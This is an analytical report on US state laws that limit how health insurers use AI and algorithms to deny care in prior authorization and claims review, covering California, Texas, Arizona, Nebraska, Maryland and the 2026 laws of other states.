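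The federal rules fill in some of what the act's fairness duties leave out. They forbid discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in tools that support patient care decisions, and federal officials have confirmed that these include tools for prior authorization and utilization review. Insurers covered by the rules must not only avoid discriminating but also keep looking for risks of discrimination and reduce them. Other insurers may follow the rules voluntarily.

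For the rest of the act, the guidance mostly repeats the statutory list and does not define a group dataset or a delay. Its summary of the physician requirement omits the part about reviewing the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. The statute still binds insurers, but an insurer that relied on the summary alone would miss the part that matters most for a case like Cigna's.

A year later, the California Department of Insurance's *Instructions for Utilization Review Policies and Procedures Filings* (2026) required insurers to submit their current review policies by August 1, 2026, through SERFF, the electronic system for state insurance filings, where the public can read them. The department told insurers to describe the specific procedures by which they follow the law, not simply restate it, which is more than the DMHC's affirmations required. However, its suggested headings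 cover medical directors, denial notices and time limits but not software, so what an insurer discloses about its tools may depend on how seriously it takes a single paragraph of the instructions.

That paragraph also goes a little further than the act. Under the act, a tool may not deny care, while the instructions provide that a tool "may not be used to" deny it. If a physician denies a request after reading a tool's recommendation, the insurer has arguably used the tool to deny care. The difference probably has no legal force, because the department warns insurers not to treat the instructions as legal authority, but it bears on the question the act leaves most open.

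### Penalties and enforcement so far

Either regulator can impose an administrative penalty for each failure to meet a requirement of the review section, after notice and a chance for a hearing. The section doesn't set the amount. A willful violation is also a crime for health plans, but not for disability insurers. The DMHC must check each plan's compliance with the whole section during its periodic on-site surveys and discuss its findings in the survey report. These surveys would be the most natural place to audit a decision tool. The AI provisions give patients no express right to sue, but patients could try suing under the Unfair Competition Law, as the Cigna plaintiffs did.

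As of December 2026, neither regulator is known to have penalized an insurer under the AI provisions or published an audit of a tool. The California Department of Managed Health Care's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) describes fines between $200,000 and $2 million for late appeals, faulty denial letters and similar failures, but it links none of them, including the Cigna penalty, to AI. The Department of Insurance's guidance and its 2026 filing instructions mention no enforcement either. This search is incomplete because the newsletter covers only some of the DMHC's actions in 2025, and none of these documents would record a penalty from the second half of 2026.

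The lack of known enforcement actions is also little evidence of whether insurers comply, because enforcement comes years after the conduct. In 2025, the DMHC fined Blue Shield of California over claims it had mishandled between 2020 and 2024, and the AI provisions are less than two years old. Patients also have difficulty detecting violations, as the Cigna case showed.

### SB 306: dropping the review altogether

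In October 2025 Newsom signed another bill by Becker, SB 306, which deals with the same complaints without regulating software. It bars insurers from requiring prior authorization for services that they nearly always approve. Fierce Healthcare's *Newly passed California laws tackle prior authorization* (2025) sets out the timetable. The state had until July 1, 2026 to tell insurers what data to collect, and insurers must report it by December 31, 2026. By July 1, 2027 the state must publish the services that insurers approve at least 90% of the time, and from January 1, 2028 those services will need no prior authorization. An insurer may reinstate the requirement for a particular provider because of fraud or clinically inappropriate care.

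Suppose insurers get 1,000 requests for a type of scan and approve 950. An approval tool could clear the 950 in seconds, but doctors' offices would still have to prepare all 1,000 requests, and 50 patients would still be denied. Under SB 306, doctors' offices would not send the requests, and insurers would pay for the 50 scans they would have refused. With no approval decision to make, the question of whether a tool or a physician made it would not arise.

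The weakness of the 90% figure is that it comes from a system with review. Doctors may not request a scan they expect the insurer to refuse, so the high approval rate could partly reflect deterrence. If so, use of some services will rise once review ends. The legislature seems to have allowed for this by requiring the state to publish reports on the law's effects and having the law expire at the start of 2034.

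SB 306 leaves SB 1120 in place but ends review of the requests that software already approves with the least controversy. The remaining requests will be those that insurers refuse more often, where it matters most whether a physician reads the file.

Newsom vetoed a companion bill, AB 512, that would have cut the deadline for ordinary electronic requests from five business days to three. He worried that insurers would have to decide with incomplete information and might deny more requests. Shorter deadlines would also have given insurers a stronger reason to automate.

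### The vetoed bill: AB 682

Newsom signed SB 1120 but has vetoed several other AI bills. The day after he signed it, he vetoed a general AI safety bill because it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, Reuters' *California governor vetoes contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported. In September 2026 he vetoed two AI bills meant to protect health care workers, as Johnson reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026). On the same day, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), he signed protections for clinicians' own judgment when they use AI in patient care. Those protections cover the treatment of patients, not insurers' reviews.

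The veto that bears most directly on insurers came on October 6, 2025, and blocked AB 682, a bill by Assemblymember Liz Ortega that was mainly about disclosure. In *Asm. Liz Ortega Introduces Bill Requiring Public Reports* (2025), she complained that statistics on insurance denials were not public and promised a count of those made with AI. The bill was broader than SB 1120 because it covered all kinds of claim denials, including administrative ones, but it did not limit how insurers used software.

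Under the final version, insurers would have had to publish their approval and denial rates for prior authorization and report to the regulators how many claims they denied, for what reasons, and how much the claims were worth. They would also have had to break the figures down by procedure, diagnosis and, from 2029, by patients' age, sex, ethnicity and disability. AGORA's *California AB 682 (Health Care Coverage Reporting 2025)*, a copy of the text in a database of AI legislation, includes among the required figures the number of denied claims that were "at any point" processed, adjudicated or reviewed with AI or other predictive algorithms.

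That count would have been hard to interpret. "At any point" would have covered a claim for which AI only turned a fax into data before a physician denied it. But insurers might have left out code-matching tools like PxDx because they don't make predictions. The clause also applied only to "contested" claims, which the bill elsewhere lists separately from denied ones. Even so, the public would have learned more from a rough count than it knows now.

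The California Nurses Association, the bill's sponsor, argued that the DMHC had once published denial figures and should do so again. Insurers' associations replied that the reports would require large investments in data systems, and dental plans said they could not gather some of the data. The DMHC expected to spend more than $3 million a year on the work. The bill passed 66 to 3 in the Assembly and 31 to 3 in the Senate.

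In his veto message, which the California Legislature's *AB 682 (Ortega)* (2025) reproduces, Newsom wrote that he supported transparency but that AB 682 would duplicate and conflict with the reporting under SB 306, which he had just signed. He didn't mention AI. His objection is fair for the prior authorization figures, which overlap, but weaker for the rest. SB 306, as he described it, collects data on which services need prior authorization, so it would not show how many claims insurers deny after treatment or how many of those denials involved AI. In January 2026 the Assembly dropped the veto from its agenda without overriding it, according to LegiScan's *CA AB682*.

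## Texas, Arizona and Nebraska: three ways to limit the machine's part in a denial

California's act does not settle how far a physician may rely on a tool's recommendation when denying care. Texas, Arizona and Nebraska each passed a law in 2025 that bears on this question, and their wording differs enough to give different answers. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025), published that August, lists them among four states that had enacted laws on insurers' use of AI since the start of the year. The fourth, Maryland, relies more on reporting.

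### Texas: "wholly or partly"

Texas's SB 815 bars companies that perform utilization review from letting an automated decision system make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". The bill passed 30–0 in the Senate and 116–13 in the House. The law took effect on September 1, 2025, but covers only plans issued or renewed on or after January 1, 2026. A plan that renewed in December 2025 therefore stayed under the old law for most of 2026.

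The act defines an automated decision system as an algorithm that uses "data-based analytics" to make, suggest or recommend decisions. The system need not involve AI, because the act counts any computerized procedure made up of steps as an algorithm. Cigna could hardly deny that PxDx is such a procedure, but it could argue that comparing two billing codes is not "data-based analytics", which the act does not define.

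The Texas ban covers denials of care as unnecessary, inappropriate, experimental or investigational, but not approvals. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) overstates the ban when it describes Texas insurers as free to use AI only for administrative support and fraud detection. Those are the act's two express exceptions to a ban on denials, so software can still approve a knee scan. The act also does not define "administrative support". Turning a fax into data surely qualifies, but an AI summary of a patient's chart is harder to classify, since a summary that omits a key fact can produce a denial.

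The word "partly" leaves unclear whether a tool may recommend a denial. The Texas Legislature's *Committee Substitute for S.B. No. 815* (2025), an earlier Senate version, would have barred companies from using a tool "in any way to suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a denial, so a physician could not have received a recommended denial. Legislators cut the list to "make", which gives insurers a good argument that recommendations are now legal.

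But legislators kept "wholly or partly", and a tool that partly makes a determination must be doing something short of issuing it. They also kept a definition that covers tools that only suggest or recommend, which would be odd if the ban could never apply to them. An insurer could answer that the broad definition matters for a different provision, which lets the insurance commissioner audit any automated decision system used in review "at any time".

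The earlier version also required insurers to tell patients whether AI had played any part in handling their claim, and the denying physician to practice in the same or a similar specialty as the requesting doctor. The final act dropped both requirements, but it requires denial letters to describe the screening criteria and name their source, where the old law required only one or the other.

Nobody with a stake in SB 815 has explained very well what "partly" means. The House committee's *Bill Analysis* described the aim as stopping AI from being the "sole basis" of a denial, a weaker rule than the text sets. The Texas Association of Health Plans' *89th Legislative Session Highlights* (2025), from the insurers' trade group, presents the law as a ban on "AI-only" denials that reinforced existing law. The Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) describes it as requiring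 a qualified human reviewer to make the determination, but does not discuss what the reviewer may look at. The regulator's view may not settle the matter, because under another 2025 Texas law, SB 14, courts do not have to defer to state agencies' interpretations.

### Arizona: "independent medical judgment"

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) never mentions AI. Before an insurer denies a claim or a prior authorization request for lack of medical necessity, its medical director must "individually review the denial". The director must use "independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on a recommendation from "any other source".

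Under the bill as introduced in the Arizona Legislature, AI "may not be used to deny a claim or a prior authorization" on any ground involving medical judgment. MACPAC grouped Arizona with the states whose rules cover only AI, which fits the original bill but not the text that passed. The phrase "any other source" in the passed text includes a language model, a table of codes, an outside vendor's report and a nurse's note.

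This avoids arguments about whether a system is AI or an algorithm, and it also addresses a problem that exists without software. The Cigna nurse who entered a mother as the patient in her newborn's case would count as another source. But the act gives the regulator no list of insurers' tools and no new power to inspect them, and it has no definitions or penalties of its own.

The phrase "review the denial" is a little unfortunate because it implies that someone or something has already produced a denial for the director to check. The act does not mention the patient's chart or the treating doctor's reasons, so any duty to consider them has to come from the requirement of "independent medical judgment." An older statute requires that a director with an active Arizona medical license make the denial, according to the summary in the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175*.

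In *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026), the Arizona Medical Association, the doctors' group behind the bill, presents it as a national precedent on AI. Unlike the Texas act, the Arizona law applies from a fixed date, July 1, 2026, regardless of when a plan renews.

### Nebraska: "the sole basis"

Nebraska allows AI to contribute to a denial. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) prohibits only using an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm" as "the sole basis" of a decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Other states adopted similar rules in 2026.

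The AI provision is one section of a broad law on prior authorization that became operative on January 1, 2026. Insurers helped shape the law. In *Ensuring Transparency in Prior Authorization Act Signed into Law*, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska credited its partnership with the state's hospital and medical associations.

LB 77 does not define an AI-based algorithm, so a system of fixed rules may fall outside the AI provision. Under a separate section, a physician must make every adverse determination in prior authorization, or a clinician in a similar field must if the requesting provider is not a physician. That section does not cover claims review after treatment, so a code-matching system like PxDx could fall outside both provisions. Other Nebraska insurance law might still apply to it.

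In other respects, LB 77 gives patients and regulators more than the Arizona act does. A company that uses AI in utilization review must disclose this to the state, its network providers, its members and the public. The state may audit the company's automated system at any time and may hire an outside firm to do so. Companies may not reward or penalize reviewers based on how many denials they issue, but they may still reward speed, the pressure Debby Day described at Cigna.

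### A denial after ten seconds

Mrs. Hale, an invented patient, is 74 and has nurses visiting her at home to treat a surgical wound. The wound reopens, and her doctor asks the insurer to authorize thirty more days of visits. The insurer's machine-learning tool compares her with past patients, predicts that she no longer needs nursing, and recommends ending the visits. A properly licensed physician opens the case and clicks "agree" ten seconds later. Her plan is state-regulated, and all the laws were in force when the insurer sent the denial.

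At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about 40 words in ten seconds. But none of the four states sets a minimum review time, so a ten-second review is evidence of a violation but not a violation by itself.

The denial is probably unlawful in California, where the clinician must decide by "reviewing and considering" the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's circumstances. A regulator would need to prove that this physician did not do so. The access log might show that nobody opened the doctor's letter about the reopened wound. The insurer could reply that the physician had read the file earlier that day, but the log should also show whether that is true.

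The denial is probably unlawful under the Texas text for a different reason. The regulator would need to prove that the tool is an automated decision system, which is easy because it recommends decisions, and that its recommendation formed part of the determination. A denial letter that repeats the tool's reasoning would be strong evidence. The regulator would not have to show that the physician failed to think. The insurer's best defense is that legislators deleted "recommend" from the ban and that the physician made the whole determination, but the second claim is hard to believe when the physician had time to read little besides the recommendation.

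Texas rules also normally require the insurer to give the treating doctor a chance to discuss the case before it issues a denial, with one working day as the standard. If Mrs. Hale's doctor never got that chance, the regulator could act for that reason alone.

In Arizona the denial is probably unlawful too, even though the physician reviewed the case individually. The regulator would have to prove that the physician either exercised no independent medical judgment or relied only on the tool's recommendation. The physician might testify that experience made the answer obvious. The regulator could rebut this by asking what the physician knew about the reopened wound at the time.

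The insurer has its best chance in Nebraska. A physician made the determination, as LB 77 requires, and the insurer can argue that the physician's agreement was a second basis for it. The act requires a physician to consider the pertinent medical records when hearing an appeal but not when making the first denial, which suggests that legislators did not mean to require it there. A regulator would have to prove that the physician contributed nothing. Judge Drozd's reasoning about a medical director who merely "pushes the button" would help the regulator, but he was interpreting a different text.

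Changing the facts shows where the laws diverge. The entries below are readings of the statutes and not rulings.

| What happened to the request | California | Texas | Arizona | Nebraska |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tool denied it and no clinician looked | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| The tool recommended denial and a physician agreed in ten seconds | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Uncertain |
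| The same, but the physician first read the whole file | Lawful | Disputed | Lawful | Lawful |
| A fixed-rule tool recommended denial and a physician agreed in ten seconds | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful if the rules count as "data-based analytics" | Probably unlawful | Probably lawful |

Texas is the only one of the four states where a careful physician might still break the law. If the physician reads the file and then cites the tool's prediction as one reason for the denial, the tool has arguably made part of the determination. Because of this ambiguous adverb in the law, which Texas may not have intended, a cautious insurer there would not show its physicians the tool's recommended denials. Mello's group at Stanford wants insurers everywhere to do this for the harder cases.

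A regulator would also learn more from many cases than from Mrs. Hale's alone. Suppose the logs show that one physician decided 400 cases in a month, typically in ten seconds each, and followed the tool in 396. That looks bad, but a physician would also agree often with an accurate tool. The cases the tool got wrong, for instance because it missed a document, are more revealing. If the physician agreed with the tool just as quickly in those, the insurer would struggle to argue that anyone was checking.

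### What the regulators have done so far

Regulators can prove that a reviewer lacks the right license much more easily than they can prove that the reviewer didn't think about the case. Cigna paid $50,000 under a Texas consent order, a settlement that a regulator issues with the company's agreement, after non-physicians conducted reviews. The state needed only its older licensing rule, which it could enforce by a desk audit, in which examiners check records without visiting the company. Such an audit would not catch the physician in Mrs. Hale's case unless the examiners also asked for time logs.

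In May 2026, the Texas Department of Insurance proposed rules to carry out SB 815. Its explanation of the proposal repeats the ban on automated denials without saying what "partly" covers, and also applies the ban to workers' compensation reviews. The proposal would also require a denial notice to identify the clinician who made the determination, by name or national provider number, so that a patient or doctor could check the clinician's license. The department's *Proposed and Adopted Rules for 2026* (2026) shows that it adopted the rules in November, effective November 29.

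In June the department had also issued *Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0003-26* (2026), which sets out its expectations for AI at every company it regulates. When a company uses AI for a consequential decision, a person should "review and agree with all decisions before action is taken". Mrs. Hale's physician arguably did that, so the bulletin's general standard is weaker than SB 815. The department plans to monitor AI through examinations, product filings and complaints. SB 815 sets no penalty, so the department must rely on its other enforcement powers.

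A separate 2025 Arizona law ended the requirement that the medical director sign each written denial of prior authorization. The state's insurance regulator responded with a bulletin, which ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* summarizes. Insurers must still keep internal records of which medical director was responsible, and they risk administrative action if they fail to document that person's identity or qualifications. An examiner could learn from these records whom to question about independent judgment, but not how that person reached the decision.

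Neither the Texas bulletin nor the summary of Arizona's bulletin reports a penalty under the new laws. The lack of reported penalties means little so far, because Arizona's law is five months old and regulators can examine a company without announcing it.

Nebraska's act does not direct the state to write rules on AI, and it sets no penalty for breaking the AI provision. An insurer generally has seven days to decide an ordinary request once it has the necessary information, and if it misses the deadline, the care counts as authorized. Mrs. Hale would get her thirty days of nursing if the physician took too long, but she would have to appeal if the physician denied the request after ten seconds of review.

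## Maryland: counting the denials in which software was used

A regulator in California, Texas, Arizona or Nebraska would have to open the insurer's logs to learn that a tool had recommended ending Mrs. Hale's nursing visits. Maryland requires insurers to report some of this information. Every quarter, they must tell the state in how many of their adverse decisions (Maryland's term for adverse determinations) they used AI, an algorithm or other software. The requirement comes from HB 820, which the governor approved on May 20, 2025, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), and which took effect that October.

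Most of the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) comes from California's law, and it has the same eleven duties, from the rule on group datasets to the ban on indirect harm. The clearest change is that insurers must review each tool's performance, use and outcomes at least once a quarter, where California requires only periodic review. As in California, the act sets no measure of accuracy, and insurers don't have to send the review results to the regulator.

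Some smaller differences in wording could matter in a dispute. Maryland lists three kinds of patient information a tool must use but joins them with "or", so a tool that uses only one seems to comply. However, its ban on tools that "deny, delay, or modify" care is not limited to medical necessity. An earlier version barred only discrimination that federal or state law prohibits, but the final text, which the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 795* (2026) reprints, bars any "unfair discrimination". California's legislators instead narrowed their ban on discrimination.

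Maryland also already had a stricter physician rule. Mary Kwei explained in a presentation to a state workgroup, *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials*, that a physician, or a panel that includes one, must make every adverse decision. That physician must be board certified or eligible in the specialty of the treatment under review and know the treatment from clinical experience. California's doctors tried and failed to get such a specialty rule.

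HB 820 still does not settle how far the right specialist may rely on a tool. It bans tools from denying care but requires insurers to count the denials in which they used one, so legislators must have expected software to play some part in lawful denials. If a specialist had clicked "agree" on Mrs. Hale's denial after ten seconds, the regulator would have to argue that the tool had replaced the physician's role, which the act forbids.

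### One number per quarter

Maryland insurers already filed quarterly reports on denials and appeals under a 1998 law. In *Bulletin 25-15* (2025), the Maryland Insurance Administration told them about a revised form with a question on AI. ResourcePro's *Maryland Updates Insurance Carrier Reporting* gives January 30, 2026, as the deadline for the first report on the new form, covering October to December 2025.

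The AI question is the last of twelve items on the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances*. Insurers enter the total number of adverse decisions in which a tool "was used in making the decision". The form does not define "used", and insurers do not break the number down by tool, type of service or outcome.

Elsewhere on the form, insurers sort denials into twelve service categories and list how many appeals succeeded in each. The AI number is separate from those tables, so the regulator can't use it to check whether patients win appeals more often when software took part in the denial. BillTrack50's *MD HB697* (2025) describes a fuller option, a bill that would have required detailed quarterly reports on insurers' use of AI, but it died in the same session.

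The share of denials involving a tool is not public. In *Questions for Group Discussion*, slides she prepared as the state's insurance commissioner, Marie Grant said the first AI counts would appear in the annual report for 2025, due in December 2026. That report can cover only one quarter of AI use, since the reporting duty began in October 2025. Insurers should have filed four quarterly counts by the end of October 2026, but the regulator does not appear to have published any of them as of December 5. The Maryland Insurance Administration's public *Appeals and Grievances Power BI Dashboard* lets readers compare insurers' denials and appeals by year and service, but none of its eight tabs covers AI.

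### What counts as "used"

When the numbers are published, they may be hard to compare. Suppose two insurers, A and B, run identical software and each receive 10,000 requests in a quarter. At each insurer, the software approves 8,500 requests and refers 1,500 to staff, and physicians deny 1,000 of those. The physician read an AI summary of the chart in 600 of the denials, and in 150 of those the tool also recommended denial.

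| What the insurer takes "used" to mean | Denials it reports | Share of its denials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software screened the request first | 1,000 | 100% |
| The physician read an AI summary | 600 | 60% |
| The tool recommended denial | 150 | 15% |
| The tool made the decision | 0 | 0% |

If A takes the first reading and B the third, A reports 100% and B reports 15%. A reader would conclude that A relies far more on software, although the two companies do the same thing. Both can defend their answers, A by citing the phrase "other software tool" and B by citing "in making the decision." An insurer's lawyer might prefer the last reading, since an insurer that reported any number above zero would then be admitting a violation of the ban. But that reading would make the question pointless, so it is probably wrong.

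Trends over time would be as unreliable as comparisons between insurers. If A adopted B's reading the next year, its share would fall from 100% to 15% without any change in how it reviews requests. If the regulator used reported shares to choose which companies to examine, the insurer with the broadest reading would attract the most attention. Washington's percentage measure could have the same problem unless insurers agree on what to count.

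California's vetoed AB 682 would have settled on a very broad reading. A better fix is to count each stage separately. In its September letter, *Workgroup to Study the Rise in Adverse Decisions MHA Comment Letter* (2026), the Maryland Hospital Association asked the state to find out whether insurers use AI to pick claims for review, apply clinical criteria, or recommend or make decisions. With separate counts, A and B would have filed the same figures.

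Even then, the count would not show whether software causes denials. Finding out would require a comparison with similar requests that staff handled without the tool, and an insurer that screens every request with software has no such requests.

### The denials Maryland does count

All the published figures predate HB 820. The newest are in the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Health Care Appeals & Grievance Law 2024 Report* (2025). Insurers issued 111,426 adverse decisions in 2024, up 2.1% from 109,123 in 2023. Five companies, three of them in the CareFirst group, accounted for about 85% of the total. The table also includes Kaiser for contrast. The table's rates are calculated from the report's counts, using membership at the end of 2024.

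| Company | Adverse decisions, 2024 | Per 100 members | Share that were for drugs | Share that patients or doctors appealed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CareFirst BlueChoice | 27,754 | 6.7 | 69% | 13% |
| Cigna Health and Life | 26,388 | 16.0 | 54% | 3% |
| UnitedHealthcare Insurance | 19,706 | 6.2 | 46% | 7% |
| CareFirst of Maryland | 12,162 | 37.2 | 85% | 11% |
| Group Hospitalization and Medical Services (CareFirst) | 9,065 | 29.7 | 84% | 13% |
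| Kaiser Foundation Health Plan | 1,963 | 1.1 | 4% | 10% |

Denial rates vary widely among insurers, and software is only one possible reason. Kaiser's plan works with its own medical group, so doctors and insurer may settle many disputes before they become formal denials. The rates for the two smaller CareFirst companies are so high that their counts of denials and members may not cover the same people. Drug requests made up 57.4% of all denials, so an insurer's total depends heavily on how it manages prescriptions. Any comparison of these figures with the share of denials involving AI has to account for these other factors.

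Small categories can also change quickly. Denials of mental health care rose from 652 to 1,627, and CareFirst BlueChoice issued 1,077 of the 2024 denials. Maryland law now requires an insurer to explain the increase when its denials for one type of service grow by 10% in a year or 25% in three years. The explanation must include any change in "medical management" that contributed, which would arguably cover a new review tool. If the insurer is candid, the regulator could learn more about a tool's effect from this explanation than from the AI count.

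Patients and doctors filed 11,526 appeals with insurers in 2024, which Maryland calls grievances. Insurers overturned 49.9% of the denials they reconsidered and modified another 3.6%. They changed 6,172 decisions, or about 5.5% of the year's denials. A reversed denial was not necessarily careless, because the doctor may have sent a missing record with the appeal. The hospitals want insurers to report the reason for each reversal, which would separate careless denials from those reversed because of new records.

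The last step is a complaint to the regulator, which can send the case to independent reviewers. The regulator received 1,145 complaints in 2024 and investigated 395. In 264 of those (66.8%), it reversed or modified the decision, or the insurer backed down during the investigation. People who get this far probably have stronger cases than the roughly 90% of patients who never appealed, so the high reversal rates don't show that half or two thirds of all denials are wrong.

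All these counts leave out most Marylanders. The regulator said about 17.4% of people under 65 had state-regulated coverage, and 329 of the year's complaints fell outside its jurisdiction.

### A workgroup on rising denials

In 2025 the legislature also set up a workgroup to study why adverse decisions were rising and to recommend common definitions, better reporting and ways to reduce them. It first met on November 19, 2025, twelve days before its report was due. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Adverse Decisions Workgroup Draft Work Plan* (2026) lists an interim letter report on December 1, 2025. The group requested an extension the same day, which moved the final deadline to December 1, 2026. The final report does not appear to be public yet.

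The hospitals' evidence to the group describes a much steeper rise than the 2.1% in the regulator's figures. The Maryland Hospital Association's *Workgroup to Study the Rise in Adverse Decisions MHA Comment Letter* (2026), from July, reports that the dollars insurers denied for hospital care grew by 47% between 2019 and 2024. For Medicare Advantage plans alone, denials on medical necessity grew by 233%. The association has a stake in this because its members lose the money. Both sets of figures could still be right, since they cover different years and the regulator counts neither Medicare Advantage denials nor administrative ones.

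In the July letter, hospitals complained that audit vendors working for Medicaid plans were issuing "algorithm-based denials". HB 820 doesn't cover those plans, so the AI count will exclude their denials however insurers interpret "used". In September the association asked the state to extend the act's protections to Medicaid plans.

Kwei's presentation to the group included no figures on AI, although insurers had by then filed at least two quarterly counts. She reported that Maryland is helping to test an NAIC evaluation tool, which examiners would use to review an insurer's AI systems. An examiner who looked at the software could find out what A and B had each counted.

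### What the 2026 bills would have added

Delegates Wu, Schindler and Terrasa introduced HB 795 in February 2026. If a patient appealed a denial that an insurer had made "using" a tool, the bill would have required a person to review the denial and check that it complied with HB 820. Insurers would have reported how many such appeals they reviewed, broken down by type of claim and policy and by the member's race, gender and profession. If, within six months, appeals of one tool's denials exceeded a threshold set by the commissioner, the insurer would also have had to review the tool and report its findings.

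The vagueness of "used" would have mattered more under HB 795. An insurer that reads the word narrowly under HB 820 only lowers the number it reports, but under HB 795 it would also have avoided the human reviews and the tool review. HB 795's trigger was also weak because it counted appeals, not reversals, so a bad tool might never have reached the threshold if its denials fell mostly on patients who seldom appeal. The sponsor withdrew the bill on February 23, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026).

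A second bill, HB 1385, dealt with accuracy more directly. It would have required an audit of a review tool to include a licensed professional's own evaluation of patients' records, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). That would have stopped an insurer from judging its tool only by comparing it with past denials. BillTrack50's *HB1385* (2026) lists the bill as dead on April 13.

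HB 1563 passed, and it does not depend on what "used" means. The bill first proposed to bar insurers from denying covered emergency room care solely because the patient turned out not to have an emergency. Legislators replaced that ban with a power to examine insurers, in force since June 1. The Maryland General Assembly's *Chapter 165 (House Bill 1563)* (2026) lets the commissioner examine an insurer that shows a pattern of denials for services in, or related to, an emergency department. The insurer must hand over all related documents, including those its review contractors hold. The commissioner may also send the decisions to independent reviewers at the insurer's expense.

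Independent reviewers could judge whether the denials were right, however they were made, which the AI count can't show. But the review is for denials related to emergency room services, and insurers reported only 61 denials of those services in 2024, out of more than 111,000 denials. The phrase "related to" may let the commissioner include hospital admissions that began in an emergency department, which would be a larger group. The same act requires the annual report to cover denials of care after a hospital stay, such as admission to a nursing facility. Grant's slides schedule those categories for the report due in December 2027.

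### Cigna and the cheaper code

Insurers can also pay less for care without judging it unnecessary. In downcoding, the insurer changes the code on a doctor's bill to one for a simpler, cheaper service and pays that amount. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Consent Order* (2026) of March 13 describes a Cigna policy on codes for office visits and similar services, which have levels based on complexity. Cigna identified doctors who billed the higher levels more often than their peers. When it disputed the level of a claim, it lowered the code based on its own assessment and paid the lower rate. A doctor who disagreed had to appeal and send more documentation.

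HB 820 probably does not cover this case. Cigna accepted that the patient needed the visit and disputed only how complex it was, so there was no adverse decision for a physician to make or for Cigna to count. The order also does not mention AI or an algorithm, so it is unclear how much of the process relied on software.

The regulator relied on an older law that requires insurers to handle claims on time. Within 30 days, an insurer must pay a claim, refuse all or part of it and give the reason, or state what further information it needs. Changing the billing code is not one of these options. The law does not mention software and, like California's old physician rule in the PxDx case, did not need to. Indiana now has a law specifically on downcoding.

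Cigna agreed to pay $80,000 and to stop the automatic reductions within 30 days. *Maryland orders Cigna to halt underpaying doctors or give cause* (Hille and Bazos, 2026) reports that a complaint from the state medical society started the case, and that the regulator checked four other large insurers and did not find them downcoding. Cigna told Hille and Bazos that its policy followed American Medical Association guidelines and affected about 1% of the physicians in its national network. Cigna reprocessed the affected claims back to October 1, 2025, but the regulator did not know how many there were.

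## The laws of 2026 and the bills that failed

State legislators introduced 45 bills on health insurers' use of AI in the first half of 2026, according to the consulting firm Manatt Health's newsletter *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Manatt counts six that became law, while Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven. The two lists overlap only in part and together name nine states, not counting Maryland.

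In the table below, the Washington row is based on the statute. The other rows are based on Manatt, Becker's and two law-firm summaries, the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) and *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). A dash means none of these summaries reports such a rule. A "clinical peer" is, broadly, a reviewer in the same kind of practice as the provider who made the request.

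| State and bill | Who may deny | What software may do | Disclosure | Audit and reports to the state | Takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alabama SB 63 | A person must take part | Assist, using the patient's own history | To patients | Yearly certification | October 1, 2026 |
| Colorado HB 1139 | A qualified professional must review | Assist, but not on group data alone | — | Periodic accuracy audits; report on AI use | January 1, 2027 |
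| Georgia SB 444 | A person, with a clinical peer taking part | Take part in decisions | None to patients or doctors | — | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3114 (downcoding) | A clinical peer, under a 2024 law; a person must make or review any downcoding | Flag claims for downcoding | Notice of downcoding | — | January 1, 2028 |
| Indiana HB 1271 (downcoding) | A health professional must check the record | Contribute to downcoding, but not as its sole basis | — | — | July 1, 2026 |
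| Iowa HF 2635 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer | Do the first review, but not be the sole basis of a denial | None on AI | None on AI | July 1, 2026 |
| Minnesota | A person must review | Assist | To patients | Disclosure of AI use | August 25, 2026 |
| Utah SB 319 | A reviewer using independent medical judgment | Recommend, but not as the reviewer's only source | To patients, doctors and the public | Disclosure of AI use | January 1, 2027 |
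| Washington SB 5395 | A licensed physician or other health professional | Approve requests; aid a denial, but not as the sole means | Reviewer's credentials in each denial notice | Audit of AI policies; yearly share of denials aided by AI | June 11, 2026 |

RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), an industry article, identifies four rules common to the year's laws: a clinician makes the final decision on denials, decisions reflect the individual patient, insurers disclose their use of AI, and someone continues to monitor the tools. The first two roughly describe the laws on utilization review, but the other two do not. Iowa has no disclosure or reporting rule specific to AI, and Georgia does not require insurers to tell patients or doctors that they use it.

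### Washington: the percentage of denials "aided by" AI

Washington's bill passed 49–0 in the Senate and 94–0 in the House, and the governor signed it on March 23. The Washington State Medical Association (WSMA, 2026) says it developed the bill with the state's hospital association and a surgeons' group.

Much of the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) follows California's law. A clinician must consider the same things before denying a request, so the ten-second denial of Mrs. Hale's nursing visits would probably be unlawful in Washington too. The act includes eight of California's eleven duties, leaving out the bans on supplanting clinicians' decisions and on causing harm, and the duty to describe the tools in written review policies. It also allows audits only of the insurer's "policies and procedures" for using AI, whereas California's regulators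 may inspect the tool itself.

Washington's act is clearer than California's about approvals because it expressly lets algorithms process and approve requests. It also handles simple software more neatly than Nebraska's. Its definition of AI covers systems that learn from data, which leaves out a table of codes, but a separate sentence bars any "algorithm" from denying care as medically unnecessary without human review.

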